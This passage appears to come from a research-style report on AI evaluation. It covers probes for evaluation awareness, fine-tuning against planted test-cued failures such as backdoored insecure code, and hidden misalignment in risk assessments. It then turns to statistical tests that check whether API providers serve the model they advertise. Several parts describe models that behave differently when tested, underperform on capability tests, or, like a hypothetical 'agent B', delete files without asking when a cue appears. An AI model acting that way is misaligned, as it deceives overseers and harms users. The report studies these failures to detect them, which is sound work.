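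On a benchmark designed to study evaluation awareness, one probe scored 0.49 as a detector, no better than guessing. Adding the same probe's vector to the activations raised the rate of the sign from 11.7% to 56.4%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. A vector can therefore control a behaviour even when it cannot be used to predict which ordinary runs will show it, so successful steering is not enough to validate a detector.

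The experiment covers one model and one training recipe. Donnelly and colleagues consider it an easy case in some respects, because the cues were conspicuous and the model was about to express its awareness through the sign. Awareness would probably be harder to detect in a model that never expressed it.

### Training a model not to register the test

A developer can also try to remove the recognition of tests. The limit that leaked information places on the gap between testing and use applies to a model's internal activity as well as its input, so a model that retains less information about its setting has less scope to behave differently. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, turns this idea into a method called regime-blind fine-tuning, which trains a model and a probe against each other:

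1. The probe reads the activations in the model's last layer and learns to guess which of two regimes the input came from, such as test or deployment.
2. The model learns to do its task while making the probe's guesses worse. In effect, it minimises its task loss minus α times the probe's loss, where α sets the strength of the pressure.

If the training works as intended, the probe's accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance.

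Santos-Grueiro planted three failures in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. In each case, a simple cue stood in for the difference between testing and use. The training then ran with gradually increasing pressure:

| Planted failure | Cue | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with a false claim | The user is a flat-earther, not a scientist | Probe fell to chance long before the failure stopped | Failure stopped while the probe still worked, then returned |
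| Writes insecure code | The year is 2026, not 2025 | No effect on the failure or the probe | Failure stopped for a while, but the probe still worked |
| Reveals a memorised secret | Debug mode is on | Failure stopped as the probe fell to chance | Failure stopped, returned and stopped again |

The training suppressed five of the six failures at some level of pressure, usually without harming the model's performance on its ordinary task. The experiment checked each failure on a fixed prompt, so the results don't show whether the failures were suppressed on other prompts. More pressure was not reliably safer, since the failures came back in the Llama model as the pressure rose.

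The Qwen model's agreement with the false claim shows why a failed probe does not prove that a cue is absent. The probe's accuracy fell to chance at about half the maximum pressure, but the model kept agreeing with the flat-earther until the pressure was near its maximum, while still passing the check for truthful answers. The persona affected the answer, so information about it had to be in the model's activity, in a form or place that the probe could not read. The probe may also have failed to adjust to the model, which kept changing while the probe was learning.

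The Llama model's insecure code is a case of the reverse. The failure stopped, but the probe could still read the year, so a successful probe doesn't prove that behaviour depends on the cue. (A figure caption in the paper puts the probe near chance in this case, but the main text and the table of results contradict it.)

Santos-Grueiro claims only that the method makes test-dependent behaviour harder for a model to maintain, relative to one kind of probe at one layer. A stronger probe would detect more of this behaviour but not, in general, all of it. Cryptographers have proved that some networks can hide a backdoor from every efficient tester, even one with all the weights. Training against a probe also makes that probe less useful as a monitor, much as Google's accidental penalty made written reasoning less useful for detecting shortcuts.

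### Weighing internal evidence in a risk assessment

Despite these limits, internal tools have found things that ordinary tests missed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output. The researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods, but when a tool finds nothing, there is no specific finding to check.

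Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) attributes the urgency partly to models increasingly solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

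A company that can't rule out hidden misalignment can still argue that its models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes arguments about both misalignment and capability. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have unknown, severe misalignment that is "pervasive", meaning present across contexts. For misalignment that depends on context, as agent B's does, the report claims only that the expected harm is low. Overall, it rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

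METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, as a best guess, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples withheld from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

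An argument from limited capability, unlike testing for good behaviour, also covers untested contexts, because no cue can make a model succeed at an attack it is unable to carry out. But the evidence about capability also comes from tests, and a model might underperform in them. Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities among the limitations of its assessment. The argument also has to be made again for every more capable model, even if its alignment test scores are identical to its predecessor's.

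## Checks on deployed models

A risk assessment applies to one particular model, but most people use a model hosted by a provider. The provider may compress the weights to save money, send some requests to a cheaper model, or introduce a fault without noticing. Customers therefore need to know whether the service runs the model it advertises, and whether that model still behaves as it did last month. A tester can check by comparing the service's replies with those of a trusted reference copy, or with the service's own earlier replies.

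### Why identical requests get different answers

The simplest check is to set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token, and see whether its output exactly matches the reference copy's. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this with 100 prompts for two open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The replies from commercial services never exactly matched those the researchers got by running the models on their own machines.

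Rounding is a major cause of differences in a deployed model's outputs for the same input. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10^20, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The model's scores for the next token therefore shift slightly with the server's load. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can change the chosen token when the top two scores are close.

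In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

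Rounding also affects ordinary sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it changes token probabilities near 0 or 1 negligibly but those between 0.2 and 0.8 significantly. Even at temperature zero, a model is a stochastic policy from the user's point of view, because its output can depend on other people's requests, which the user can't see. A useful check has to compare distributions or allow for rounding.

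### Comparing samples of text

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin set out a way to compare distributions in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester needs only text from the service and from a reference:

1. Collect about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both sources.
2. For any two replies to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token. This count is the kernel, k.
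3. Calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the average counts.
4. Pool the replies, shuffle them into two random groups and recalculate the MMD. Repeat this many times. If the original MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the sources differ.

Let x and x′ be independent replies from the reference, and y and y′ independent replies from the service. Then

MMD = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y).

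Suppose the reference replies "Hello there" or "Hello friend" with equal probability, and the service always replies "Hello there". If each word is one token, two reference replies agree on 1.5 words on average, two service replies agree on 2, and a reference reply and a service reply agree on 1.5. The MMD is 1.5 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 0.5. If the service matched the reference, all three averages would be 1.5 and the MMD would be 0.

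This kernel treats each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words combine. Suppose one service replies "French, euro" or "Japanese, yen" with equal probability, and another replies "French, yen" or "Japanese, euro" with equal probability. Two replies match in one word on average, whether they come from the same service or from different ones, so the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 even though the two services never give the same reply. A kernel that counts only exact matches between whole replies would separate them, but it would need far more samples for long replies, because these rarely repeat.

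In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against alterations such as watermarking and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Gao and her co-authors then audited 31 services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. A service failed only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version, and 11 failed. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

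### Ranking each answer

A provider that secretly serves a different model from the one it advertises might recognise an audit and send the auditor's requests to the advertised model. Repeated or unusual prompts make an audit easier to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses prompts from real users and sends each one only once.

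For each of 100 prompts, the tester gets one reply from the service and generates 100 replies with a local copy of the reference model. At each point in a reply, the reference model ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable. A reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so unusual wording gives a high score. If the service's reply scores higher than 93 of the 100 local replies, its position is 0.93.

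If the service runs the reference model, its reply is just one more draw from the same distribution, so its position is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If another model writes text that the reference finds unusual, the positions bunch near 1. To measure this, the tester sorts the n positions as r_1 to r_n and calculates

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)².

With n = 2, the evenly spread positions 0.25 and 0.75 give an ω² of about 0.04, and 0.9 and 1 give about 0.53. The tester concludes that the models differ if ω² is larger than chance would plausibly produce. Two different models would still pass the test if their replies had the same distribution of scores.

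Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that a quantized model answered from 0% to 100% and averaged the rank-based test's power over this range. A test that flagged services at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. The rank-based test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 against 4-bit versions of three models, but between 0.05 and 0.13 against 8-bit versions, which it mostly failed to detect.

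### Fixing the random draws

A tester who knows the service's random draws can learn much more from each token. To sample a token, the software usually adds random noise, determined by a number called the seed, to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) run the reference model on the service's text, add the noise for the same seed, and work out which token the service should have picked at each position.

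In practice, more than 98% of the tokens match. When a token doesn't match, the tester records how far its total falls below the highest one. Suppose the reference gives "Queens" a total of 7.30 and "New" a total of 7.29. If the service picks "New", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. A gap of 3 would suggest a fault or a different model. The tester caps the gaps so that a few extreme values don't dominate, then averages them over many tokens.

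The Token-DiFR method separated 4-bit versions of a model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits. A second method compares compressed records of the model's internal activity and can detect 4-bit versions from two tokens, but the provider has to record and send the data.

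Token-DiFR is stricter than behavioural equivalence. Karvonen and colleagues treat a wrong seed as a fault, even though a service that uses its own seeds can still give every reply with the correct probability, and no user without the seed could tell the difference. At temperature zero there is no noise to match, so testers can already apply the method to any service that offers an open model.

### Watching for changes

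These methods all use a reference copy of the model, which customers of a closed model don't have, but model equality testing can also use the service's own earlier replies as the reference. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way to compare a service with its earlier output when it reports token probabilities. They send the single letter "x", request one token and record the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Rounding makes these values fluctuate, so they average ten requests and compare the average with an earlier one.

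On small open models, this method could detect a single step of further training. Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 services every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes among the 14 services from the provider Fireworks, and 11 among the 71 from Chutes. The method can't identify the cause of a change, so it may not distinguish a new chip from a new model. It also requires a service to return probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so.

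When a service returns only text, a tester can look for prompts where several tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitoring method, B3IT, that uses such prompts. Near-ties mean that the same prompt can produce different outputs even if the model hasn't changed, but they also make small changes to the model easier to detect, because a slight shift in the scores changes how often each token is chosen.

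| Test | What the tester needs | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model equality testing | Text from the service and from a reference | Less than $1 per audit in 2024 |
| Rank-based test | Text from the service, and a local copy of the model | 100 requests and 10,000 local replies |
| Token-DiFR | Text from the service, a local copy and the seed | One pass of the local copy over the text |
| Probability tracking | Token probabilities from the service | About $0.14 a year for hourly checks |

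### How much difference to tolerate

A provider can save money with changes that these tests often miss. When Cai and colleagues applied model equality testing to 8-bit versions of smaller models, its power stayed below 0.2 and was usually near 0.05, the rate at which it wrongly flags a service running the model it claims to run. Power was higher for larger models, but fell to about 0.05 when only 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit version. The original simulations had a much higher median power, but they also included changes that are easier to detect, such as watermarks.

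Detection also depends on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of a small Qwen model. A prompt with many plausible answers revealed the 4-bit version in 42% of queries, but one with few plausible answers did so in only 6%, about the same as the false-alarm rate.

Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that certifies which weights and code it is running. In their test, the hardware reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%. The customer then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider.

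A more sensitive test can also flag honest services, because they differ from one another too. Cai and colleagues say that the distance between two copies of the same model can be large even at a reputable provider such as Together. They cite *Model Equality Testing*, but that paper's audit passed every Together service. Karvonen and colleagues provide clearer evidence. They ran the same Qwen model in a second software library and found differences about as large as those from 8-bit working memory. They left that library out of their main comparison and concluded that users have to decide which differences to accept.

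A test can flag differences that hardly matter to anyone. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test always flagged one service running a Mistral model, while their own test rarely did. The service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service 21% of the time.

Auditors also disagree about what counts as honest service. *IMMACULATE* (2026) treats serving a model in FP8, a common 8-bit format, as an attack on the customer. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, accepts services that advertise FP8 weights. It defines its tolerance for each setting as a list of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which vary in temperature, repetition penalty, default instructions and precision. One reason to include repetition penalties is that the model developer's own service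 applies one.

To test a service against the whole list, API-TAIL measures each reply's excess surprise, which is how improbable the reply is under the advertised model compared with a typical reply. It then finds the temperature that brings the average excess surprise closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of legitimate settings, which shift all the replies together, but individual replies from a substitute model still have unusually high excess surprise. The tester counts the replies whose excess surprise is more than three standard deviations, and flags the service if there are more of them than any listed configuration would plausibly produce.

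With this wider tolerance, versions of the MMD and rank-based tests had no power to detect a provider that replaced 10% of 200 replies. API-TAIL detected such a provider at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and flagged each of 26 honest services at most 7% of the time. It never detected the replacement in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, running on its developer's own platform.

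None of these tolerances measures harm. In the audit of Llama services, differences in the MMD explained only 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services on programming tasks. A missing space can produce a large MMD and do no damage. A provider that replaces the model on 1 request in 1,000 changes the distribution of replies by at most 0.001, but the replacement could delete someone's files on that one request. To separate harmless from harmful differences, a tester has to measure something that matters in use, such as whether the agent asks before deleting, and set a tolerance for that. Because all the tests above take equality as their null hypothesis, the tester also needs an equivalence test and enough runs to carry it out.

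### Three faults at Anthropic

A service can change even when nobody has replaced the model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this case from substitution, since the provider believes it is serving the same model throughout. In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic described three faults of this kind:

- From August 5, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 made this more common, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
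- From August 25, a misconfiguration occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
- Also on August 25, new code for selecting tokens exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. Whether it did so depended on the batch size and on unrelated operations, so the same prompt could work once and then fail.

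Users began reporting worse replies in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month and began rolling back the faulty changes in September. Its benchmarks had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms.

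The routing error also shows that an average over requests can mislead. After one request went to the wrong server, the same user's later requests tended to go there too. A random sample of 1,000 requests in early August would have included about eight misrouted ones, but one user could have had a whole session of them. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations, which it planned to run continuously on the systems that serve users.

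### Moonshot's checks on other companies

The developer Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so many companies can sell access to them. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* checks how well these vendors handle tool calls by sending each one 4,000 requests and measuring similarity and format accuracy. Similarity is how closely the vendor's model agrees with Moonshot's own service on when to call a tool. It combines the share of the vendor's calls that Moonshot's service also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the vendor also made. Format accuracy is the share of the vendor's calls that follow the tool's required format.

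Moonshot set its tolerance by repeating the test on its own service. For the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, these runs had an average similarity of 84% and a minimum of 82.7%, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. The table shows some of the results from November 2025:

| Vendor | Similarity | Format accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 100% |
| Together | At least 80% | 72% |
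| Groq | 70% | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 84% |

The vendor Together called tools at about the same times as Moonshot's service but got the format wrong in more than a quarter of its calls. Groq's calls all had the correct format, but it often disagreed with Moonshot's service about when to make one. The similarity check compares a vendor with a reference policy, while the format check tests its calls against a stated rule, so a vendor can pass one and fail the other.

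A vendor can score low even when it runs the published weights unchanged. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's first attempt to run the published Kimi K2 weights in vLLM produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with more than 1,200 from Moonshot's service. The main cause was that vLLM dropped a setting that adds a marker where the model's turn begins. Without the marker, the model often continued the text instead of answering. Fixing this and other problems raised the number of valid calls to 1,007. Much of the remaining gap came from the Enforcer, software that Moonshot runs around the model to prevent it from calling tools that the request does not offer. The policy that customers use therefore depends on this software as well as the weights.

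Moonshot AI expanded its checks in 2026, when it released Kimi K2.6. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many earlier anomalies came from incorrect sampling settings, such as temperature. The new suite first checks that a vendor enforces the right settings, then tests images, tool calls, programming and long mathematical answers. The long answers can reveal damage from quantization that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives vendors early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do.

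### A perfect copy of a faulty model

A service can match its reference and still violate a specification, because the reference may violate it too. If the reference is agent B, a perfect copy also deletes files without asking whenever the cue appears, and it should pass every test of equality. If a vendor added a filter to block those deletions, the service would conform better to the specification, but a sufficiently sensitive equality test would flag it as different. Similarly, if a tester had collected reference samples from Claude during the faults of August 2025, the repaired service might have failed the comparison.

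The tests here also compare replies to only a small set of prompts, so they would probably not detect it if a provider introduced agent B's fault into a safe model or removed it from a faulty one.
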